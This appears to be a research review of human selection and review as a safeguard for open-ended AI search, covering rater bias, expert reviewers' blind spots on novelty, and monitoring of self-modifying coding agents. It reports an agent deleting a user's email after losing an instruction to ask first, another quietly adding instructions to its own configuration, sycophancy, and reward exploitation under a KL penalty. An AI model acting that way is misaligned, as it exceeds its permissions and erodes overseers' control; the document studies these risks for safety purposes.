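The neuron experiments and RLHF optimized a fixed reward, and the arenas compared finished models, so none of these cases comes from an open-ended system whose users choose what it builds on. Picbreeder did have human selectors, but the main purpose of a Picbreeder picture is to appeal to people, so the search had little to exploit. The closest precedent is the breeding of flat-faced dogs, where people selected a feature they liked and the animals suffered as a result. The danger is greater than in Picbreeder when people select theories, programs or plans, which can appeal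 to them and still be wrong.

### When taste moves with the search

Sheth and colleagues warn of a slower process in which the judges themselves change. People could see so many machine-made artifacts that their preferences adapt to the machine, the reverse of what was intended. Sheth and colleagues also fear that wrong scientific claims or biased policies could gradually come to seem normal.

Approval ratings could miss a gradual shift in what people like. Suppose people most like faces that are one unit more exaggerated than the faces they are used to, and the search supplies them. If people's idea of a normal face then moves halfway toward what they have seen, their favorite moves half a unit each round, or ten units after 20 rounds. Their approval stays the same throughout, because each face is one unit beyond what they are used to at the time.

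Sheth and colleagues don't measure such a shift, and the other studies are only loosely related to it. In the song-download experiment, information about popularity changed what people chose, but that doesn't show they came to enjoy different music. Most French bulldog owners wanted another, but they may have liked flat faces before getting their first.

Ponce and colleagues kept showing each neuron a fixed set of reference images while other images evolved. Responses to the reference images stayed steady or fell slightly, so the rise in response to the evolved images was due to the images and not to the neuron becoming more excitable. A picture-breeding site could do the same by mixing old pictures into new grids and asking users to rate them again. Comparing these users with people who hadn't seen the evolved pictures would help separate the effect of exposure from changes in fashion.

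A change in taste may be an improvement. Someone who breeds pictures for a month may learn to appreciate things a newcomer would miss, and Woolley and Stanley valued human selectors partly because their criteria can change. But approval alone doesn't show whether a selector has learned in this way or drifted.

### Defenses and their limits

Giving judges better information has the most direct support. The white lines corrected the false impression of a grasp, and in Chandna's experiment the missing text accounted for much of the difference between guessing and learning. In both cases the judge could check a known fact, which isn't possible with a question of taste.

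Using several judges helps if their errors are independent. In the bell-curve example, averaging four judges cuts the variance of the bias to a quarter, and the value of the best of 1,000 candidates rises from 2.3 to

3.24 / √1.25 ≈ 2.9.

If the judges share half of the variance in their bias, four of them raise the value only to about 2.5, and no number of judges can raise it above 2.65. For rare, huge errors, the median of three judges' scores is safer than the average. If a candidate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of badly misleading each judge, the chance that it misleads at least two of the three is only about three in a million.

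Wen's judges seem to have shared many of their errors. Their ratings of programs correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the programs were correct. If their errors had been unrelated, the correlation between judges would have been about 0.49² ≈ 0.24. Judges who use different methods should therefore help more than extra judges of the same kind. For example, OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that its user trials missed, though the company overruled them.

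Delaying judgment gives errors time to show. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the French arena, bold text was much less strongly associated with votes after several exchanges than after one, but the association between vocabulary and votes was about the same. Users chose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer use made them less susceptible to formatting. Wen's team took the correct answers to its reading questions from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests how much care a trustworthy judgment may need. Few searches could collect such careful judgments for every candidate.

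Limiting the strength of selection helps most when bias has a heavy tail. In the heavy-tailed example, a program could choose at random among all candidates that score above 3. Their average value is about 1.3 no matter how many candidates the program tries, while the top scorer out of a million has almost no value. If bias follows a bell curve, the same rule loses real value, so the right limit depends on errors that nobody has measured.

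The KL penalty in RLHF is another limit, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. A model can raise its average reward a great deal while barely increasing the penalty if it behaves almost exactly as before but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Kwa's team notes that capping the reward prevents this.

Keeping variety makes mistakes easier to reverse. OpenAI could withdraw its update within about a day because it still had the earlier version, and a search that archives its artifacts can likewise resume a line of development it had neglected. But variety doesn't correct the judges' biases. If people overrate confident answers, a quality-diversity search may fill every category with them, because it still uses people's ratings to choose the best answer in each.

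## When people cannot see the value of a machine's discovery

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject something worth keeping. This error is harder to catch because a rejected artifact usually disappears before anyone can learn its value, while an overrated one stays in use, where its faults may eventually show.

People can fail to appreciate a good discovery because they don't understand it. They may also understand it but not foresee its later use. For example, many top-rated Picbreeder images had parents that were not top-rated. Or they may see what a discovery is but dislike it because it is unfamiliar.

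These failures need different remedies. Explanation helps people who don't understand an artifact. If the artifact's use doesn't exist yet, nobody can explain it, so the search has to keep the artifact in case a use appears later. Dislike of the unfamiliar may fade on its own, or after the artifact passes a test that doesn't depend on taste.

A low rating rarely shows which failure occurred. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, for being "too removed from reality", according to *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022). The editors may have disliked an unfamiliar theory or failed to see what physicists would do with it.

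### Papers that took years to catch on

Citations give a rough record of when scientists recognized a paper's value. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if its references brought together two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. The paper earned more credit if the two journals usually kept different company:

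difficulty of a new pair = 1 − cos(J₁, J₂),

where J₁ and J₂ record how often recent papers had cited each journal alongside every other journal. The cosine is 1 if the two records have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose papers had cited the first journal alongside three others 3, 0 and 5 times, and the second alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The cosine is (18 + 0 + 15) / (√34 × √49) ≈ 0.81, so the difficulty is only 0.19. A paper's novelty is the sum of the difficulties of its new pairs.

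By this measure, 89 percent of the papers had no novelty. Wang's team called the top 1 percent in each field highly novel and compared them with papers that made no new combinations, adjusting for field, number of authors and length of the reference list. Highly novel papers had 57 percent higher odds of being among the 1 percent most cited in their field, which would raise a 1 percent chance to about 1.6 percent. But they also had 15 percent higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth instead of the middle.

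Highly novel papers were recognized late, and mostly in fields other than their own. Over the first two years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. In their own fields, they trailed for seven years and never gained a significant lead, but their odds of being among the most cited in other fields were 95 percent higher than those of ordinary papers.

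In a highly novel 2004 paper, Denk and Horstmann described putting a tissue-slicing device inside an electron microscope so that the machine could photograph a block of tissue layer by layer. Researchers now use the method to try to map the brain's wiring. Both components already existed, and much of the method's value came from what others did with it. The paper didn't join the most-cited 1 percent in biology until 2012.

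Slow citation doesn't always mean that people misjudged a paper, because follow-up research takes time. Wang and colleagues also excluded any new combination that nobody reused within three years, which may make novelty look more fruitful than it was. Still, a search that relied only on early judgments from specialists in an artifact's own field would tend to miss novel work that is slow to be cited.

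Careful reading doesn't seem to give reviewers much foresight either. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared review scores for papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with a citation-based measure of how disruptive the papers later became. The two had essentially no correlation. The most disruptive tenth included 10.3 percent of the rejected papers and 9.5 percent of the accepted ones. Reviewers also check whether papers are sound, so this doesn't mean their work was useless, but their scores would be a poor guide in a search for stepping stones.

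### Do reviewers mark down novelty?

None of this shows that reviewers dislike new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at an American medical school to test whether reviewers penalize novelty. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them out of 10 without knowing who had written them. They measured a proposal's novelty by the extent to which it combined keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

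Scores dropped by 2.67 points from the bottom of the novelty scale to the top. But a little novelty raised scores, and most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals.

The team could randomize who read a proposal but not how novel it was. The 2.67 estimate comes from 689 scores, adjusted for topic, the author's record and features of the proposal such as its references and figures. Without adjustments, the drop was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjustments isolate the effect of novelty, but they can't rule out that highly novel proposals really were worse on average.

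Boudreau's team did find evidence against two other explanations. If reviewers had simply been unsure about novel proposals, their scores should have varied more, but they didn't. If reviewers had been protecting their own territory, they should have been hardest on novel proposals close to their own research, but the team found no sign of that. The team concludes that reviewers misread ideas that fall outside the established way of thinking. If so, reviewers mark novel proposals down more because they understand them poorly than because they dislike them.

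Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest from it, probably because they noticed more faults. The team had assigned proposals to reviewers at random, so this is good evidence that expertise itself lowered the scores.

Other studies of funding have similar findings. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a Swiss program in which scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings and fewer awards. *Choose Your Moments* partly blames the averaging of reviewers' scores, because novel ideas rarely get high marks from everyone.

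Journals seem to treat novelty differently. Teplitskiy's team studied 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the rejected ones. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, a substantial gap given the average acceptance rate of 32 percent. Reviewers were roughly neutral about novelty, but editors favored it even among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally. Manuscripts whose references mostly followed familiar patterns had a larger advantage, 19.9 points, so the best strategy was to combine something new with mostly conventional references.

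Reviewers may also treat risk and novelty differently. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined 103,164 funding cycles of the main research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, measuring risk in four ways, including how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. The riskiest tenth of grants won renewal 4 to 11 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, yet more novel grants were renewed more often. All these grants had already been funded once, so the study can't show how novel ideas fare on their first attempt. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones produced papers that patents cited more often, which suggests that reviewers were turning away some useful work.

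The studies measure novelty differently, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Teplitskiy and colleagues also point to a theory that novel ideas do well when their authors can persuade skeptics with results, which would explain some of the difference. Reviewers can see results in a manuscript but have to imagine them when they read a proposal. An open-ended search could therefore develop an unfamiliar artifact for a few rounds before people judge it.

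### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Board games are a cleaner test because the rules determine whether an unfamiliar idea works. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game in which players place stones to surround territory. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues write in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) that AlphaGo's move 37 in one game completely surprised both Lee and the commentators.

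AlphaGo could play the move without human approval, and its victory gave professionals a reason to study what they hadn't understood. Lee later said that the program's style had made him doubt moves he had always thought were right. In his words, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

Other professionals seem to have drawn the same conclusion. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional Go moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program preferred. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

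Players also became more adventurous. Shin's team found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves unlike any on record, and this break with the past began to come earlier. Before 2016, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower on the team's quality index than other moves, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap almost closed:

−0.61 + 0.52 = −0.09.

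The evidence suggests that players learned something more general from the programs than a set of moves to memorize. Their play also improved on the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and when they replied to opponents who had departed from its recommendations. It improved between moves 21 and 50 as well, when almost every game had reached a position no one could have memorized.

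Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and they can't separate the influence of one famous move from that of years of practice with strong programs. But the timing is striking after such a long flat period. People had overlooked good moves for decades, and they could learn to play better once a machine showed them that their habits were losing them games.

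### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

The Go players mostly had to work out the lessons for themselves. Schut's team instead tried to teach people what AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing only against itself.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans, and called these patterns concepts. They kept concepts that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. Each concept also had to be teachable, so they tested whether another AI agent could learn it from examples. They then collected chess positions in which each concept mattered.

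Four of the world's best grandmasters first chose moves for a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
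| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw 36 or 48 puzzles across the three stages, so these percentages mean that the players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

In one example of what the grandmasters were learning, one of them moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first have moved it elsewhere, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice a few moves later for long-term advantage, which goes against one of the first principles of chess. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and solved two of four afterwards.

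The experiment shows that people can probably learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but 11 additional correct answers are little evidence for any stronger claim. The final positions may have been easier than the first ones, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced without AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues had also filtered out the concepts that another AI agent couldn't learn, so the results provide little evidence about whether people could learn the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge.

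In the last stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one. Schut's team suspects that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. If so, they had found the right idea and rejected it because it was unfamiliar.

### Proofs that people had asked for

In mathematics, people can be certain that a discovery matters before they understand it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November 2026. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael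 Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after it, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

At one line per second, the first version would take 197 days to read without a break, and the second about 21 hours. Nobody had to read either one to know that the result was important, because mathematicians had already judged the question worth answering when they posed it, and had wanted the answer for more than 160 years. The proof checker verified that the result was correct.

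A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct but can't judge its value. It would accept a valid proof of a statement that nobody cares about. A famous proof could also contain an idea of great value elsewhere, which the checker would not detect.

Earlier that month, Gangloff observed in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that AI had contributed to mathematics in 2026 by pursuing fixed objectives within a largely fixed set of concepts. One example was the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask and which definitions to write down. An AI system that did the same would have to choose which of its own conjectures to try to prove and which to share. Gangloff expects selecting results to become the bottleneck as generating them becomes easy.

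A machine's discovery is therefore hard to judge when it is a true and potentially valuable answer to a question nobody asked. No one is waiting for the answer, and its value can't be shown by winning a game. Its value is especially hard to predict if it is a new definition.

### Whether people have to keep up

Hughes and colleagues argue that an open-ended system has to remain understandable to people. Their definition requires artifacts to be learnable, but if artifacts become too complex, seeing earlier ones no longer helps people predict later ones. The system is then no longer open-ended for human observers, though it may still be for a more capable observer.

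They illustrate the limit with a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles. At first, each article helps with later ones. Once the reader's memory is full, the reader starts to forget earlier material, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule.

Hughes's team concludes that any open-ended system worth building must explain its discoveries well enough for human observers to follow them. They suggest automated tools for interpreting what a system has learned, or systems designed to teach. They also want the system to point out unexpected artifacts that might be important, because a search through all of mathematics could otherwise end up pursuing obscure theorems.

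Part of this argument is true by definition and doesn't show that a system has stopped making discoveries. The definition also concerns prediction, which is not quite the same as understanding. A Go player might learn to predict AlphaGo's moves without knowing why they work. The practical part of the argument is more persuasive. People who can't tell what an artifact does or why it matters can't give informed guidance about what to build on next. They may also miss a danger or fail to use a helpful discovery.

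There is also a good case for letting machines pursue discoveries that people don't yet value. AlphaZero became stronger than any person without studying human games, and some of its best ideas broke rules that grandmasters had long followed. A panel of professionals with a veto over AlphaGo's moves might well have blocked move 37. The ICLR scores suggest that expert approval would also be a poor filter for ideas that later prove disruptive. People can also benefit from a discovery they don't understand. Schut's team accepts that a more accurate cancer diagnosis helps even if doctors can't learn the reasoning behind it, though they think teaching doctors the reasoning would bring further advances. Herrmann and Schmidhuber would remove the human filter altogether.

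But people chose the test in each of these successes. AlphaGo and AlphaZero found their own moves, but people had defined what counted as winning. A diagnosis is useful because patients want to know whether they have cancer. Hughes and colleagues note that people find AlphaGo's play novel and learnable largely because people invented Go. If nobody has chosen a test, a system that ignored human judgment might keep learning, but people would have little reason to expect its discoveries to be worth anything to them.

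The two positions are compatible if people don't have to approve of every step. A search can keep an artifact that nobody yet appreciates and build on it, as long as people can later learn enough to judge where that line of work is going. Professional Go players learned to judge AlphaGo's moves after it had played them, which made them better players and didn't limit what AlphaGo could discover.

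Explanations need checking too. Wen's experiment showed that people can accept wrong answers because the arguments for them sound right, and a system rewarded for satisfying explanations could learn to give convincing but wrong ones. Schut's team guarded against this by testing the grandmasters on new positions instead of asking whether they felt they understood. This test works well where someone can write new problems with reliable answers, which may not be possible for a new theory or work of art.

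Teaching also takes up the human attention that a search is supposed to save. In Schut's experiment, four of the world's best chess players studied at most 13 concepts between them. A system that made thousands of discoveries would have to choose which to explain first, and to choose well it would already need a way to predict which ones people would find worthwhile.

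## Proposals for human selection and review as a safeguard

Researchers who study open-ended systems have proposed several ways for people to keep a search safe as well as interesting. People checking for dangerous artifacts can't ignore most of what a search produces, as they could if they were only looking for interesting ones, because missing a single dangerous artifact may be enough to cause harm.

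### What people would do

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could select which artifacts reproduce, change the incentives during a search, stop an agent before it does harm, and breed the finished products further, as breeders have done with animals. Because human time is limited, the team wants to find out which kinds of input have the most influence and whether preference models could make some of the choices.

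It may be hard to tell whether changing a search's incentives worked. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies end up very different, someone who changed the incentives in a single run couldn't tell whether the change or chance had caused the result.

Human selection also comes too late when testing an artifact does the damage, as when a robot controller wrecks the robot. Ecoffet's team suggests working on this problem with the innovation engine, the program that evolves pictures for 1,000 categories. Researchers would give it lists of desirable and forbidden categories. The challenge would be to fill the desirable categories without ever producing a picture that scores high in a forbidden one.

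People can stop an agent only if the stop control works. Sheth and colleagues relay a report about OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, in which a user had told an agent to ask before acting on the user's email. When the agent's working memory filled up, it lost that instruction and began deleting messages, and the user couldn't stop it remotely.

Hughes and colleagues include human guidance in the minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building, with the system alerting people to unexpected artifacts. But they say that directing such a system toward an objective without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

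Sheth's team gives the longest list of safeguards. It proposes having people filter what passes into the next round. It also proposes layered review, in which cheap monitors check everything and send suspicious cases to more capable or more expensive supervisors, some of which could be AI systems that evolve alongside the search. Its other suggestions are to keep exploration close to behavior known to be safe, and to limit how complex each artifact can be or how much it can differ from the last.

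Limiting the size of each step makes individual changes easier to review, but small steps add up. A program that can change 50 lines of its code per generation can change 4,000 lines in 80 generations. A small edit can also have a large effect. In the networks behind Picbreeder, adding one node can change the whole image.

### Whether speed, novelty and safety conflict

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety in an open-ended system necessarily worsens the third. They call this trade-off structural, but they don't derive it.

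The formal argument by Sheth's team, which builds on the definition by Hughes and colleagues, shows only that novelty makes later artifacts hard to predict. Unpredictable artifacts need not be harmful, and learnability means that an observer's predictions improve over time. The team acknowledges that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment with human values.

The evidence for the trade-off is a single example, OpenClaw. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, and its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. The example shows a product growing faster than its security, which can happen to ordinary software too. Without a slower or less inventive system for comparison, it can't show that speed and novelty made the vulnerabilities unavoidable.

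A limited version of the claim does hold if people must review everything and have a fixed amount of time. If a search produces N artifacts a day, each takes m minutes to review, and the reviewers have C minutes in total, then

N × m ≤ C.

Ten people working eight hours have 4,800 minutes for review. They can review 2,400 familiar artifacts at two minutes each, or 240 unfamiliar ones at 20 minutes each, so more novelty slows review if the level of care stays the same. More reviewers would add review time, and better tools could reduce the minutes each artifact needs. Novelty, speed and care can therefore improve together until no more reviewers or better tools are available. The conflict also matters less when artifacts can do little damage, and Sheth and colleagues accept weaker guarantees for art and games.

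### Fewer choices in a maze

The best evidence that people can steer a search without tiring comes from *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014), which had users guide searches in the two robot mazes used to test novelty search. Users saw 12 robots at a time, each shown by its path through the maze. After selecting the promising robots, a user pressed one of three buttons. "Step" bred one new generation in the usual way. "Novelty" ran novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, until it had found enough new behaviors to fill the screen. "Optimize" searched for robots that finished closer to the exit.

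Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each solved both mazes five times. In a comparison experiment, five people solved each maze six times without the novelty button. Woolley and Stanley also ran automated searches, including one that rewarded robots for passing invisible markers along the correct route. The table gives averages over 30 runs:

| Method | Human choices, medium maze | Human choices, hard maze | Robots tested, medium maze | Robots tested, hard maze |
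|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 30 | 32 | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without novelty search | 149 | 1,180 | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | – | – | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the route | – | – | 22,594 | 26,954 |

With the novelty button, users solved the hard maze in an average of about seven minutes, 3.5 times as fast as novelty search alone, even though the computer had to wait for them. They made one choice for roughly every 230 robots tested. The winning robots also had simpler neural networks, averaging 0.5 hidden nodes compared with 3.3 from novelty search alone.

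Being able to see the way out does not fully explain the users' advantage. The people without the novelty button could see the maze too, and the route-following search had similar help, but both were slower. Woolley and Stanley add that the route through the maze is different from the route through the space of possible robots. A robot that gets further through the maze may still be a dead end for the search, and users could notice warning signs such as unnecessary loops in its path.

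The reduction in human choices is less certain than it looks in the table. The average of 1,180 choices had a standard deviation of 1,838, so a few very long runs probably raised it. The lack of novelty search also wasn't the only difference between the experiments, because the "Step" button made larger random changes for the people without it.

The experiment measured how quickly people could reach a known exit, so it provides little evidence about safety. Ecoffet and colleagues cite it as a reason to study whether similar combinations could also make what a search produces safer.

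### Programs that rewrite themselves

Safety matters more when the artifacts are AI agents that can change their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent analyzes its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it works and can still edit code.

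Over 80 rounds, the best score on one benchmark rose from 20 to 50 percent. The system, rather than a person, selected the parents by a fixed rule. The researchers oversaw the agents by isolating them, limiting their running time, and monitoring their performance and code changes. The archive preserved each agent's ancestry, so the researchers could trace a problem to its source and return to an earlier version. They found no evidence of harmful behavior.

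A run took about two weeks, so the system produced fewer than six agents a day, and one person could plausibly have examined every change. But a reviewer who rejected every agent that scored worse than its parent would have cut off two lines, at rounds 4 and 56, that later led to an agent that beat all its predecessors.

In a later version, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents can also rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves. The researchers kept the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents outside the agents' control, partly for safety, so people still set the direction by writing those rules. But they describe letting agents change these rules as a promising next step, and their preliminary results suggest it is feasible.

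*Hyperagents* reports that the team maintained human oversight throughout and released its logs, including every prompt and code change, for others to audit. It also warns that such systems could evolve much faster than people can audit them. Logs help only if someone reads them in time. Sheth and colleagues relay a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the resulting change in behavior two weeks later.

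*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes another system of this kind that also relies on isolation. Its agents ran without network access, and the researchers call for a new safety review before anyone gives such agents access to live systems. They acknowledge that they did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents. Isolation limits the damage an agent can do during an experiment but doesn't show how the agent would behave outside it.

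### How much one reviewer can see

Suppose a search produces 10,000 artifacts a day and a person needs two minutes to judge each one. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 42 people working without breaks. One person could judge 240 artifacts in an eight-hour day, so a single reviewer could keep up only if an automatic filter passed no more than 2.4 percent of them.

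The filter then largely determines the direction. If 100 of the day's artifacts are worth building on and the filter passes 60 of them, even a perfect reviewer can't recover the other 40. The filter's biases also shape what the reviewer can choose from. If it is biased toward foxes, as the model that replaced Picbreeder's users was, the reviewer may end up choosing among many images of foxes.

A filter for danger can pass far fewer artifacts to the reviewer, but its mistakes matter more. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 artifacts are dangerous, and a monitor flags 90 percent of those and 2 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer then receives about 209 artifacts, few enough to review in one working day, but an average of one dangerous artifact a day gets through unreviewed.

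These calculations may not hold if the filter changes over time. In one experiment, *Hyperagents* evolved agents to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. The best agents were right 71 percent of the time on new papers, compared with 63 percent for an existing AI reviewer. But during the experiment, one version accepted 25 percent of papers and a later one accepted 94 percent. If they filtered 10,000 artifacts a day at those rates, the first would send people 2,500 and the second 9,400.

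Reviewers can check the filter by spending some of their time on artifacts it rejected. If they look at 24 random rejects a day and 1 percent of all rejects are mistakes, they will find about one mistake every four days, while the filter makes almost 100 a day. A sample of this size is enough to estimate the error rate over several months, but not to rescue most of the wrongly rejected artifacts.

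People can save more time by making fewer decisions with larger effects. At the rate in the maze experiment, 10,000 artifacts would require about 43 choices, which would take less than an hour and a half at two minutes per choice. This could be enough to steer a search whose artifacts people can judge at a glance, but it would leave nearly all of them unchecked for danger.

Giving instructions at the start takes even less human effort. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes research agents that chose their own questions and wrote papers without further human input on the research. In trial runs, the one or two sentences that set the research area changed what kind of research the agents did, but AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low. The researchers concluded that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

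### What expert reviewers noticed

Two minutes is also far too little time to review a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review agents' work in depth. The reviews took days and required people who knew the exact question, so the team could study only two papers.

The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables encounters unfamiliar data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

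They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but their conclusions went well beyond their evidence. In the second project, for example, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

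Automatic reviews had already found many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. But its reviews listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They also trusted a more lenient outside AI reviewer too much, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

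Expert judgment therefore made the most difference compared with the lenient reviewer, which might have let a weak paper through. The experts also added a sense of which faults were serious enough to justify rejection. The stricter AI reviews would have rejected both papers too, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that, with only two papers to judge, both bad, nobody can tell whether those reviews recognized quality or would have rejected anything.

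The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. An expert reviewing the work at that point might have sent the agent back to a better idea, whereas a reviewer at the end could only reject the paper. Kirgis's team didn't test earlier intervention.

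The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been biased against a different approach. But a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The team planned further tests with newer models.

### Whether slower systems lose

The main objection based on competition is that developers who wait for human review will lose to those who don't. Sheth and colleagues address a milder version, that excessive caution could delay useful applications. They reply that finding risks early prevents harmful failures and the hasty overregulation that might follow. They accept that putting safety first may slow progress. Their position is somewhat unclear because they call for addressing the risks "before further development" but later say they don't want to constrain development broadly.

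Hughes and colleagues give a stronger reply, that people can't make good use of a system they can't understand or direct, so solving these problems makes it more useful as well as safer. The maze experiment supports this, because the human-steered search was faster than the automated ones. Working quickly also gives a developer little advantage if the agent is going in the wrong direction. Kirgis's agents had more than half of their model budgets left when they finished papers that the experts rejected.

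This reply is weaker when a computer can test results quickly and reliably. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its programming without anyone choosing among its agents. On the benchmark where its score reached 50 percent, it created agents two at a time, and the run took about 14 days. It would have taken 40 days if each pair had waited until the next day for approval.

Developers could avoid much of that delay by letting the search continue in isolation while people review its earlier products, and requiring approval only before release. If a reviewer found a fault, the developers could return to an ancestor without it. They would lose the work built on the faulty version, but they wouldn't have to stop after every step. This works only if the isolation holds and the reviewers can recognize the fault.

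A review that protects outsiders can take up a developer's time without making the product more attractive to customers, so a competitor can gain by skipping it. Sheth and colleagues want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems. Such a rule would remove the advantage of skipping review only if it covered all serious competitors, including those in other countries.
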